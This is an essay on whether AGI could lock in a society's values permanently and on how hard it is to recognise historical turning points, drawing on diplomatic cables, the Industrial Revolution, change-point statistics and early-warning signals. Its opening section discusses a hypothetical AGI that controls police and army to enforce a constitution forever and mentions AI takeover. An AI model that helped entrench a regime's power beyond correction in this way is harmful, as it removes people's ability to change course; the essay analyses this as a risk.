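Railway gauges and keyboard layouts have lasted for a century or two. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the very distant future, think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make a society's values last for millions of years. AGI means AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that such lasting values are possible, and the philosopher William MacAskill builds on it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

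Rulers have often wanted to make their arrangements permanent, but they have always failed because they die, their successors want different things, and rivals or unexpected events upset their plans. AGI might remove these obstacles. Suppose a government that dominates the world wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army. It stores copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally restarts an original copy to check whether the versions in use have drifted from their purpose.

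Copying can protect information very well. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted, independently of the others, a majority vote will go wrong only about three times in a million. With five copies, that falls to about once in a hundred million. But voting only helps with independent errors, so if every copy contains the same misreading of the constitution, the vote will preserve it.

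MacAskill adds that people may be able to choose the preferences of the beings that come after them. A dictatorship would not need to spy on citizens it had designed to approve of it. Extremely long lifespans could have a similar effect, since leaders who didn't die would never have to hand over power.

The argument shows at most that such a lock-in would be feasible. It assumes that someone learns to reliably give an AGI the intended goals, that one power or a stable alliance becomes strong enough to resist every challenge, and that those in charge want to bind future generations. MacAskill thinks the last assumption is fairly likely to hold, given how often rulers have tried to entrench themselves. But a ruler could want to stay in power without wanting to make their present values unchangeable.

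### Whether effects wash out

A common objection is that the effects of anything we do now, except causing human extinction, will disappear over long enough periods. Suppose the world has two possible regimes, and each year there is a 1% chance that the one in power gives way to the other. Which regime came first changes the probability that a given one is in power by about 13 percentage points after a century, and by less than a hundredth of a point after five centuries. David uses the physicists' word "ergodic" for systems like this, where the starting state eventually stops mattering. The objection, then, is that civilisation is ergodic as long as it survives.

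MacAskill doubts that extinction is a clear exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, there might be a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and anyone who thinks that matters already accepts that some differences between civilisations can last.

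The more important reply is that the rate of change may fall, as when a roulette ball bounces unpredictably but still settles in one slot. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty, and calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If their risk of losing power is 10% in each period, they have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, but they will eventually lose power. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. Whether effects fade therefore depends on how quickly the risk of losing power declines.

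Competition is the most likely thing to keep that risk high. A government might use AI to control its own people completely and still be open to attack by other governments with equally good AI. MacAskill replies that one power may come to dominate, or that defence may become so much easier than attack that borders stop moving. Both outcomes are possible but not inevitable. Some people who believe this may be the most important century in history accept that permanent lock-in is a weak point in their case. They add that the century could matter enormously even without lock-in, as the last chance to influence the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

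Time also favours lock-in, because an open society can become locked in at any point, while a perfectly locked one can never reopen. If an open world has a 0.1% chance of locking in each year, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. But this argument depends heavily on lock-in being perfect. If a locked world has even a 0.01% chance of reopening each year, lock-in lasts 10,000 years on average. The world would still spend about 91% of its time locked in, but after a million years it would hardly matter which regime had locked in first.

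MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the future will be, and that most of this reduction will come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. In the urn, the first draw happens to remove the same share of the uncertainty. MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement, and there is no record of earlier civilisations with AGI to check it against.

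If lock-in escape velocity is possible, a society could pass the point of no return before any of the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have made some of their values last for an extremely long time, if the country is the first to develop superintelligence and then uses AGI to enforce institutions based on those values. Whether the founders succeeded depends on events that have not happened yet.

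## Whether people at the time recognise a turning point

The philosopher Arthur Danto thought that an event's significance often depends on what happens later, as with the American founders. In the 1960s he imagined an "ideal chronicler" who learns of every event the moment it happens, even events in other people's minds, and records them all without a mistake. He argued that this record would still leave out much of what historians want to say about the period.

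### The ideal chronicler

*What did Danto show?* (Northcott, 2026) discusses Danto's example of the Thirty Years War. In 1618 rebels in Prague threw royal officials out of a castle window. The chronicler could describe the scene perfectly but couldn't write "the Thirty Years War begins", because nobody could yet know how long the war would last. Similarly, the chronicler would record Isaac Newton's birth as one more birth. Danto called a description that refers to later events a "narrative sentence". "The country passed the point of no return that year" is also a narrative sentence if the loss became permanent only because of what people did afterwards.

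Northcott accepts all this but thinks it has almost no practical importance, since everyone already knows that the explanation of an undecided matter has to wait. Biologists face the same difficulty when a population of animals splits in two, because they can't say whether a new species has begun to form until many generations later. People can also fail to recognise a change that is already complete because they lack the idea that would explain the evidence. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and saw no trace of the glacier that had once filled it, despite the scored rocks and stranded boulders all around them.

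An ideal chronicler would recognise many of the hidden crossings described so far. In the secret dictatorship, the chronicler could read the minds of the inner core. A chronicler who also understood lakes could measure the fertiliser running into one and announce the crossing that day. But even the chronicler couldn't identify a last chance like the counter's last visit to zero. Danto's argument therefore shows that people can't always be certain of a turning point, but not how often they can make a good guess, which may be enough to act on.

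### Two million cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) measured how well people can tell at the time which events historians will later consider important. It used 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and State Department officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, official historians selected 1,723 of these cables, fewer than one in a thousand, for a published record of the period's foreign policy. Most of the rest dealt with routine business such as officials' travel plans.

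The diplomats had never tried to predict which cables historians would want, so the team inferred their opinions from how they handled each cable. Two historians who knew the period chose 22 markings, such as a secret classification or a label for the attention of the president or secretary of state, and gave each a positive or negative weight. A cable's rating is the sum of the weights of its markings.

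To test the ratings, the team chose a cut-off and flagged every cable above it as one that historians would select. Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians did select, and recall is the share of selected cables that the ratings flagged. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 1 if the ratings flag every selected cable and nothing else, and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. Cables that were correctly left unflagged don't count towards it, so nobody can get a high score just by dismissing thousands of cables about travel plans.

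The team calculated the score for samples with different proportions of unselected cables. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the score for flagging everything.

| Unselected cables per selected cable | F1 of the diplomats' ratings | F1 for flagging every cable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (the full collection) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

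The diplomats clearly had some ability to recognise important events. Eight of the ten highest-rated cables concern the biggest events of those years, such as the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. Even on the full collection, the diplomats' ratings score more than twenty times as high as flagging every cable, although that score is still very low, at 0.05.

The score is so low mainly because the selected cables are rare. A hypothetical rule might catch 80% of the selected cables and wrongly flag 5% of the others. On the balanced sample, it would flag 1,378 selected cables and 86 others, for an F1 of 0.86, the same as the diplomats' ratings. On the full collection, it would catch the same 1,378 cables but also raise about 97,500 false alarms, and its F1 would drop to 0.03 even though its error rates hadn't changed. Anyone looking for turning points in their own time faces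 something like the full collection, because most events turn out not to matter.

The team also built a rough stand-in for the ideal chronicler, a machine-learning program that could use each cable's full text as well as its markings. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978, labelled by whether the historians had picked them, and tested it on those from 1979. The historians had selected 168 cables from that year. The diplomats' ratings flagged 770 cables, including 17 of the historians' selections, while the program flagged 200, including 27 of them. The program's F1 was about 0.15, four times the ratings' score on the same cables, but it missed 141 of the 168.

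Most of the program's advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. In Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, blamed the diplomats' many false alarms on "a kind of narcissism of the present". The program made its worst errors on cables that it rated as unimportant. It gave one of its lowest scores to a selected cable from a review of the policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified, and its sender had filed it as administrative. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights, but the other cables of the 1970s contained little that could have helped the program predict that.

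The program can be tuned to miss fewer important cables, but it then raises more false alarms. According to Scientific American, a version tuned this way discarded 96% of the cables and kept 80% of those the historians had selected. For the 1979 cables, someone would have to read nearly a hundred to find each one that mattered. That ratio might please an archivist, but not a government that had to respond to every alarm.

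Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was substantively right, but their scores may make prediction look somewhat harder than it is. Of the program's 173 false alarms, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct picks, and the historians may have left them out as duplicates. Counting these 83 as correct would raise the program's F1 to about 0.24. Nobody knows how closely a second group of historians would have agreed with the first, so the highest achievable score is also unknown.

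For hidden thresholds, a bigger limitation is that cables mostly cover events, such as coups, rather than gradual changes, such as soil getting slightly thinner each year. The study also covers only seven years, and it measures importance rather than irreversibility. Slow changes need case-by-case study.

### The Industrial Revolution

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian E. A. Wrigley compares the change that began in England between 1600 and 1850 only with the invention of farming. Hardly anyone there noticed it at the time, and people in an English street in the 1790s, who knew about the revolution in France, would have been astonished to hear that they were living through a more important one.

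The leading economists of the age missed it too. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all rejected the idea that growth could keep raising ordinary people's living standards, and they had a good argument. Production needed labour, capital and land, and the supply of land was fixed. Nearly everything came from the land, including food, wool, leather and the wood that fuelled the ironworks. As an economy grew, people had to farm poorer soil or work the good soil harder, so each extra worker and each extra pound of investment produced less. The economists concluded that growth would eventually stop, as it always had before.

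Wrigley's later chapter *The classical economists* (2016) points out that these economists knew England had advanced a great deal over the previous two centuries. They still expected the growth to end. Wrigley's main question is why it didn't, and his answer is largely coal, which provided heat and power without using up farmland or forest. The term "industrial revolution" became common only towards the end of the nineteenth century.

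*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) measures a change that people at the time were missing. It estimates productivity in England from 1250 to 1870, meaning roughly how much people produced from a given amount of land, labour and capital. For the early centuries, the estimates rely mainly on wages and population. Wages rose when plague made workers scarce and fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which would have been very unlikely if people had become more productive in between. After that, wages were higher than they would previously have been with so large a population.

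By these estimates, productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from then until 1800 (95% interval 1 to 4%), and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860 (3 to 8%). At 2% a decade, productivity would have risen by about 8% over a 40-year working life. Nobody was measuring productivity. People could observe wages, but these fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, despite rising productivity, because the population was growing so quickly. A labourer in 1800 who compared their pay with a grandparent's would have had no reason to think that a new age had begun.

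Meanwhile, the economists' central premise was becoming less true. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before about 1760, but by only 0.29% by 1860. Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy* came out in 1817, in the middle of this decline.

Even after four centuries, scholars disagree about when growth began. Many used to date it to around 1800, and some now date it to around 1500 or before 1300. One rival series shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. The simplest version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model gives a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

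Growth could still have failed after 1600. In the same economists' model, productivity growth can keep wages high for centuries and then falter, and wages slowly fall back. Even with perfect statistics, a person in 1700 might reasonably have thought England's growth was another golden age that would end like the others.

### The year 476

Later writers can also make a turning point look much sharper than it was. Textbooks usually date the end of the western Roman Empire to 476, when the general Odoacer deposed the young emperor Romulus Augustulus. But Croke (1983) shows in *A.D. 476* that no western writer of the time commented on the significance of the deposition.

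People in 476 had little reason to see that year as a turning point. The western throne had been empty several times in the previous twenty years, once for about 17 months. Julius Nepos, an earlier emperor, was still alive in Dalmatia. The eastern emperor Zeno still recognised him, as did Odoacer, who issued coins in his name. Nepos died in 480, and even in 489 people in Constantinople seem to have thought that the western throne could be restored. Whether the vacancy that began in 476 would be permanent depended on decisions that nobody had yet made.

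The earliest definite statement that the western empire ended in 476 comes from Marcellinus, an official in Constantinople who wrote a chronicle in about 518, more than forty years later. In the same chronicle, he also wrote that the western realm fell in 454, when the emperor Valentinian III murdered the general Aetius. Damascius, a philosopher writing in Athens in the 520s, wrote that Rome had already fallen by the reign of Anthemius, which began in 467.

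Historians disagree about where Marcellinus got the date. M. A. Wes thought it came from Symmachus, a Roman senator mourning the lost empire. Croke objects that a senator would more naturally have chosen 480, because the senate recognised Nepos until then. He argues that Marcellinus's date reflects the view from Constantinople. Renaissance historians adopted the date, and eighteenth-century scholars at Göttingen did much to establish it in textbooks.

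The western Roman empire ended for good, and nobody revived its throne after Nepos. Later writers added the idea that it ended on a particular day. People at the time had noticed the decline. The fourth-century historian Ammianus wrote that Rome was sliding into old age, and many others mourned the empire and looked for someone to blame. Textbook lists of past thresholds therefore show sharp crossings where people at the time experienced a long decline, and anyone who relies on them may come to expect the next crossing to be sharp as well.

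### Why gradual change escapes notice

People judge what is normal by comparison, and their point of comparison can change. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level. As stocks shrank, each new generation accepted a lower level as natural. This became known as shifting baseline syndrome.

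A baseline can move much faster than that. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week and compared this with the county's temperatures since 1981. Unusual temperatures led people to post more about the weather, but only while those temperatures were new. If a county had been unusually cold at the same time of year for more than about five years running, people stopped remarking on it. They seemed to base their idea of normal weather on the period between two and eight years earlier.

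To check whether people had adapted, the team looked at the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Very cold weather, and very hot and humid weather, made these posts more negative, and the effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure. So the weather apparently still bothered people after they had stopped finding it strange.

A moving baseline can hide a large change. If a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the weather about four years earlier, every year will seem only 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after eighty years, when the place is 4°C hotter than it was at the start. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions projections for the United States and found that, on average, 26% of years this century would seem cooler than normal.

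Twitter users are not typical of the population, and people who have stopped posting about the heat may still know from the news that the climate is warming. But the study still shows why a society shouldn't rely on its members' sense of what is unusual to detect a slow change.

The way evidence is presented also affects how people perceive change. In experiments published in 2025, Grace Liu and colleagues showed people the same warming trend in different ways. Some saw average winter temperatures, and others saw a yes-or-no record of whether a lake had frozen each winter. Those who saw the freezing record judged the impact of climate change to be larger, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The researchers attribute the difference to an illusion of a sudden shift created by the freezing record.

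A steady change can look like a turning point. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 0°C. Over eighty years, that average rises steadily from −1.5°C to 1.5°C, with individual winters varying by about a degree either way. The chance of a freeze falls from 93% to 7%, so the lake freezes nearly every winter at the beginning and hardly ever at the end. Someone looking at the record may think something changed suddenly in the middle, although winters warmed at the same rate throughout.

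A record that shows only whether something is present or absent can help people notice a slow change, but it can also make that change look sudden. Whether Italy had an emperor is a record of this kind, which may help explain why 476 is so much easier to remember than two centuries of decline.

Even people paying close attention can go wrong one step at a time. The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). Someone agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through the body, with a dial from 0 to 1,000. Each week the wearer may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but can never turn it down. The wearer can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so it seems sensible to take the money every time. At the highest settings, the pain is so bad that the wearer would gladly give back all the money to return to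 0.

One reply is that some of the steps must have been bad bargains. The wearer receives $10 million for a thousand steps. If being free of the pain is worth more than that to the wearer, then the average step did more than $10,000 worth of harm, whether or not the wearer could feel it. This assumes that the harm from each step adds up like money. Quinn's puzzle gives some reason to doubt that, because the wearer prefers each setting to the one before but prefers the first to the last.

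Whichever view of the puzzle is right, comparing each setting only with the previous one misleads the wearer. The pain would be obvious if they compared the setting with 0. Societies often do the same, because each year's budget or fishing quota usually starts from last year's. There may be no single step that anyone could have singled out as the one that went too far.

### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 with a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Readers told that the Gurkhas had won gave that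 outcome a 38% chance, compared with about 21% among those who did not know the result.

People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overestimate the chances they had given to outcomes they believed had happened.

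These results have held up well. Jieying Chen and colleagues replicated Fischhoff's 1975 experiment in a 2021 paper. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues had earlier combined 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is noticeable but not large.

Hindsight bias makes people of the past look more foolish than they were. Ricardo had all of earlier history as evidence that growth runs out, but readers today may wonder how anyone could have overlooked the steam engine. The bias also makes people overconfident that they would recognise a turning point, because past ones seem obvious. It makes memoirs and interviews poor evidence of who saw a crossing coming. A better test uses what people wrote before they knew the outcome, as the cables study did.

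### Turning points that people saw at once

People sometimes recognise a turning point straight away. Risi and colleagues mention the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, which people immediately called historic and still do. Within days of the storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789, people in France regarded it as a legitimate act of popular revolution.

All of these events happened on a known day and in front of witnesses. Their first effects were immediate, so people could compare the situation before and after without relying on a baseline that might have shifted. People could also understand what they saw using ideas they already had, as when crowds walked through a guarded border. The start of productivity growth in England had none of these features.

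An event can be recognisable even if the public can't see it. Risi and colleagues also list the discovery of DNA's double-helix structure, which took place in a laboratory. A small group of scientists already had a precise question about the molecule's structure and could tell when somebody had answered it. Something similar might work for slow changes if experts decide beforehand which measurement would count as a crossing, although that measurement may come long after the crossing itself.

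Even in these cases, people usually recognised that something important had happened before they knew whether it was permanent. The French monarchy fell in 1792 but was restored in 1814, so anyone who had declared it gone for good would have been wrong. The fall of the Bastille had a more lasting effect on ideas about who holds sovereign power, but this took much longer to become clear. In November 1989 it was obvious that the Berlin Wall had opened, but few people expected Germany to reunify within a year.

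Lists like this one also make contemporaries look better at recognising turning points than they were, because they include only the events that still seem historic. People forget most of the moments that were once called historic but led to nothing. The cables from 1979 give an idea of how many there may be. For every cable that diplomats correctly flagged as important, they flagged about 44 that the historians left out.

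## What statistical monitoring can detect

The diplomats had only their own judgement to decide which cables mattered, whereas a statistical test follows a rule set in advance. Statisticians can therefore work out beforehand how often the test will raise a false alarm and how long it will take to detect a real change. For slow changes, false alarms are often too frequent and detection often takes too long.

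### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose an economy has grown by an average of 2% a year since records began. Annual growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, so about two-thirds of years fall between 0 and 4%. Then the average rises to 3% and stays there. A single year of growth above 4% can't show that the average has changed, because such a year has a 31% chance under the new average but already had a 16% chance under the old one.

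The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, lets weak evidence of this kind build up. It keeps a running total, which Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, write as

Sₙ = max{0, Sₙ₋₁ + (Xₙ − μ₀) − kσ}

Here Xₙ is growth in year n, μ₀ is the old average, σ is the standard deviation, and kσ is an allowance subtracted from the total each year. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) sets the allowance at half the change the test is meant to detect, or half a point here.

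Each year, the statistician subtracts 2.5 from the growth figure, adds the result to the total, and resets the total to zero if it has gone negative. If growth is 4%, then 1%, then 5%, the total goes to 1.5, back to 0, and up to 2.5. Under the old average, a typical year takes half a point off the total, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once growth has shifted to the new average, a typical year adds half a point, and the total climbs until it passes the statistician's chosen alarm level.

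David Siegmund's approximation gives the average wait for an alarm when the total starts at zero:

average wait = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Δ is the actual rise in the average minus the allowance, and b is the alarm level plus 1.166. Both are measured in standard deviations. In the example, Δ is −0.25 before growth changes and 0.25 afterwards. With the alarm level at 8.8 points, b is about 5.6, and the formula gives one false alarm a century and a wait of about 15 years to detect the real rise. The table shows the wait for rises of other sizes, with the allowance adjusted to match.

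| Lasting rise in average growth | Years to detect it, at one false alarm a century | Years to detect it, at one false alarm a millennium |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2 | 3 |
| 1 point | 15 | 31 |
| Half a point | 30 | 83 |
| Quarter of a point | 50 | 190 |

Raising the alarm level to avoid false alarms adds fairly little delay when the change is large. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm level, while the delay in detecting a change grows only in proportion to it. For the one-point rise, roughly doubling the alarm level makes false alarms ten times rarer and doubles the delay.

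The test is nearly useless for detecting small changes. If it is set to allow one false alarm a century, it takes 50 years on average to detect a quarter-point rise in growth. It would also raise an alarm after 100 years on average if growth had not changed, so an alarm is only weak evidence of a change. In England, annual productivity growth rose by about 0.2 percentage points around 1600. Even with modern yearly accounts, a test allowing one false alarm a millennium would have taken roughly 240 years to detect that rise.

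The rarity of real changes makes false alarms a bigger problem, as it did for the diplomats. If growth really changes only once in a thousand years, a test with one false alarm a century will produce about ten false alarms for each real change.

### When the assumptions fail

Siegmund's formula is accurate when its assumptions hold. In one case that Chen and colleagues checked by simulation, it gave an average wait of 7.34 observations, and the simulated average was 7.31. But the formula assumes that each year's deviation from the average is independent of the last, that the deviations are normally distributed, and that the statistician knows the old average and the standard deviation.

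Economic data don't meet these assumptions. The effects of booms and recessions carry over from one year to the next. If about 30% of each year's deviation carries over, the test designed to give one false alarm a century will give one roughly every 40 years. The old average is also uncertain. With thirty years of data, its standard error is about 0.37 points, which is larger than a quarter-point rise. Reducing that error to a quarter of a point would take 64 years of stable growth.

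The formula also assumes that the average jumps to its new level all at once. A gradual rise takes longer to detect. The formula counts time only from when the effects enter the data, so if a society crosses a threshold 50 years before growth responds, the test will detect a one-point rise 65 years after the crossing.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Some computer scientists expect a change far larger than a percentage point or two. They think AI will cross a boundary, called the singularity, after which economic growth keeps accelerating. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) proposed ways to tell whether it is coming, and counted it as having arrived when growth passes 20% a year.

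In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computers and software can replace labour. If it is above 1, firms buy more computers and software as prices fall, and a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. Growth accelerates because computers also help to produce more computers. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and cheaper computing eventually stops raising growth.

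One simulation has a fixed workforce, capital that becomes 10% more effective every year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth explodes after about 70 years, although none of these assumptions changes. The elasticity makes this outcome inevitable from the first year, as long as the technology keeps improving. People in that economy would have crossed the threshold decades before the explosion, and growth figures would be a poor way to detect the crossing.

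Nordhaus applied six tests to American data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) has since revived some of them and updates the results every month.

| What the test looks for | Result in 2017 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure regularly |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
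| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, weakly | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, because the ratio might fall instead |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, weakly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures are missing a productivity boom | No | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

The clearest negative result in 2017 was for productivity, whose growth had peaked in the 1950s and was down to about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. Industries outside computing mostly didn't show the unexplained jumps in output that would be expected if businesses everywhere were getting much better technology than the figures recorded. This counts against the argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley, although Nordhaus accepted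 that they understated some gains, such as those from mobile phones.

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the goods that technology was making cheaper, which would lead fast-improving industries to dominate the economy and raise overall growth. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, goods with falling prices instead tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

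Capital's share of income had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth reaches 20% a year when that share passes 80%. At the observed pace, the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. This forecast is crude, as Nordhaus admitted. It assumes a constant pace, although the hypothesis being tested is that change will speed up. And if growth had already reached 20% a year by the time the share hit 80%, it would be obvious without a statistical test. The published version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021), still concluded that the singularity was not near, and offered the tests as a source of early warning.

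The first test would be the most useful for early warning, because the elasticity determines the outcome long before growth takes off. But estimates of the elasticity are so close to 1 that they can't show whether the true value is above or below it.

### What the newer figures show

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses 12 indicators, made up of three of Nordhaus's tests and others it added, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. Economic output, productivity and total energy use were among the neutral indicators.

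To rate each indicator, the lab takes its level in 2010, simulates how far it might have moved since 2019 if its trend had been flat, and checks where the latest yearly average falls among the simulations. An indicator in the top 20% counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5% as strong. Six of the 12 indicators were rated mild or higher, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

If the indicators were independent, that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But they overlap heavily. The lab also deliberately compared them with a flat trend, so a steady rise that began long before modern AI counts as evidence. It did this because a persistent trend could be part of a transformation. Both indicators it rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, were continuing old upward trends, so they don't suggest a recent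 change in direction.

Small movements in the data can also change a rating. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral in June 2026 and mild in July, though it described them both times as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range.

Economists disagreed even about productivity in a single year. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported Erik Brynjolfsson's view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was starting to benefit from AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth that year at about 1.9%, just below its long-run average. A tracker from the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs later showed no break in labour productivity.

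Better data for 2025 would not settle whether a new era had begun. Suppose growth had doubled, from 1.5% to 3%, in a series as variable as the one in the first example. A cumulative-sum test set to give one false alarm a century would take about nine years on average to confirm the change.

Investment may give a signal years earlier. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter reason that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and calculate that the spending makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. However, this spending reflects what the firms expect, and investors have been wrong about booms before.

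### Slower recovery as a warning

All these tests detect changes that have already begun to show. Ecologists have a method that might give warning before a system crosses a threshold, based on how the system recovers from small disturbances.

In the two-state lake, for example, a partial recovery from a storm that takes half a unit of time with no pressure takes about five units at a pressure of 0.38, just short of the threshold. This is called critical slowing down. The clear state still exists, but the forces that pull the lake back to it have become very weak.

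Nobody has to wait for a storm and time the recovery, because ordinary fluctuations carry the same information. Suppose a fraction a of each year's disturbance survives into the next year, and every year adds a new random shock with variance s². The correlation between one year's disturbance and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is then equal to a. The variance of the fluctuations settles at

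s² / (1 − a²)

If a, the correlation between each observation and the next, rises from 0.4 to 0.9 because recovery is slowing, the variance rises from about 1.2s² to 5.3s², even though the variance of the shocks, s², has not changed. *Times are changing* (Van der Bolt, 2020) compares the rising correlation to photographing a dancer every second. As the dancer tires and slows down, each picture looks more like the one before.

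Researchers usually remove the slow trend from a record first, since a trend can raise both autocorrelation and variance by itself. They then calculate the two measures within a window that slides along the record, and check whether the values tend to rise. Finally, they compare the result with randomised versions of the record, because a series whose values depend on earlier ones can drift upwards by chance.

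The method has worked on natural records. Van der Bolt and colleagues studied three sea-floor cores from the eastern Mediterranean, where deep water has repeatedly lost its oxygen. The cores cover eight such episodes, with a measurement for every 10 to 50 years. In the two deeper cores, autocorrelation and variance rose before most of the episodes.

Statistical monitoring has also worked in an experiment, where the warning came early enough to act on. In a study published in 2017, Michael Pace and colleagues slowly added nutrients to a lake and stopped when the warning measures crossed limits set beforehand. The algae died back. A second lake, which they kept fertilising, developed a large algal bloom, and a third, which they never fertilised, stayed normal.

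### Warnings in the archaeological record

Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan looked for the same signs in human societies. After farming spread through Europe, the population of many regions grew quickly and then collapsed. Their 2016 study roughly estimated population from about 8,000 to 4,000 years ago by counting radiocarbon-dated finds. In seven of nine regions, both autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse. Downey and Haas (2017), in *Early warning signals of demographic collapse*, interpret this as a loss of resilience.

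The team also looked for warning signs first and then used them to predict which communities would collapse. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) reports that the predictions were remarkably accurate. But each radiocarbon date covers a range of years, so population estimates based on these dates can make neighbouring years look alike. After running simulations, the team thought dating errors were unlikely to explain the pattern.

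Tree rings give much more precise dates. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses wood from archaeological sites in the American Southwest to count the trees felled for building each year over eight centuries. Construction boomed and collapsed several times between about AD 500 and 1300. After each collapse, people changed where they lived, how they built and how they made pottery.

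The researchers had no direct record of discontent, so they reasoned that it would affect construction. If most people conform to the majority, support for the old way of life can last a long time and then drop suddenly. As that drop approaches, unrest after a bad harvest should take longer to fade, and construction longer to return to normal.

Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of the five collapses, and randomised series produced rises in autocorrelation that strong only about 0.4% of the time. Bad weather alone couldn't explain the collapses, because the maize harvest had often been poor without causing one. Archaeologists had separately found that violence increased towards the end of three of the periods, which fits the idea that these societies were becoming fragile.

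The most important of the five upheavals came in the late 1200s, when the whole farming population left the Four Corners region, and the preceding decades show no consistent warning of it. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside causes, including a severe downturn in the climate. That period was also short, so there might have been too little data to reveal a trend. Somebody watching for these signs would have been warned of the four upheavals that Pueblo society survived in the region, but not of this departure.

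A warning may not mean that an irreversible change is coming. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compared two simultaneous transformations in the Southwest. Variance rose before both, but only one had the character of a tipping point.

### Choosing only the collapses

The Neolithic and Pueblo studies both started from societies known to have collapsed. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that selecting cases this way can produce false warning signs. They simulated populations that were not approaching any threshold but could still die out by chance, and examined only those that did. The usual warning signs appeared too often, although the populations had not become more fragile. A population that dies out by chance has generally had a run of bad years, which looks like slow recovery.

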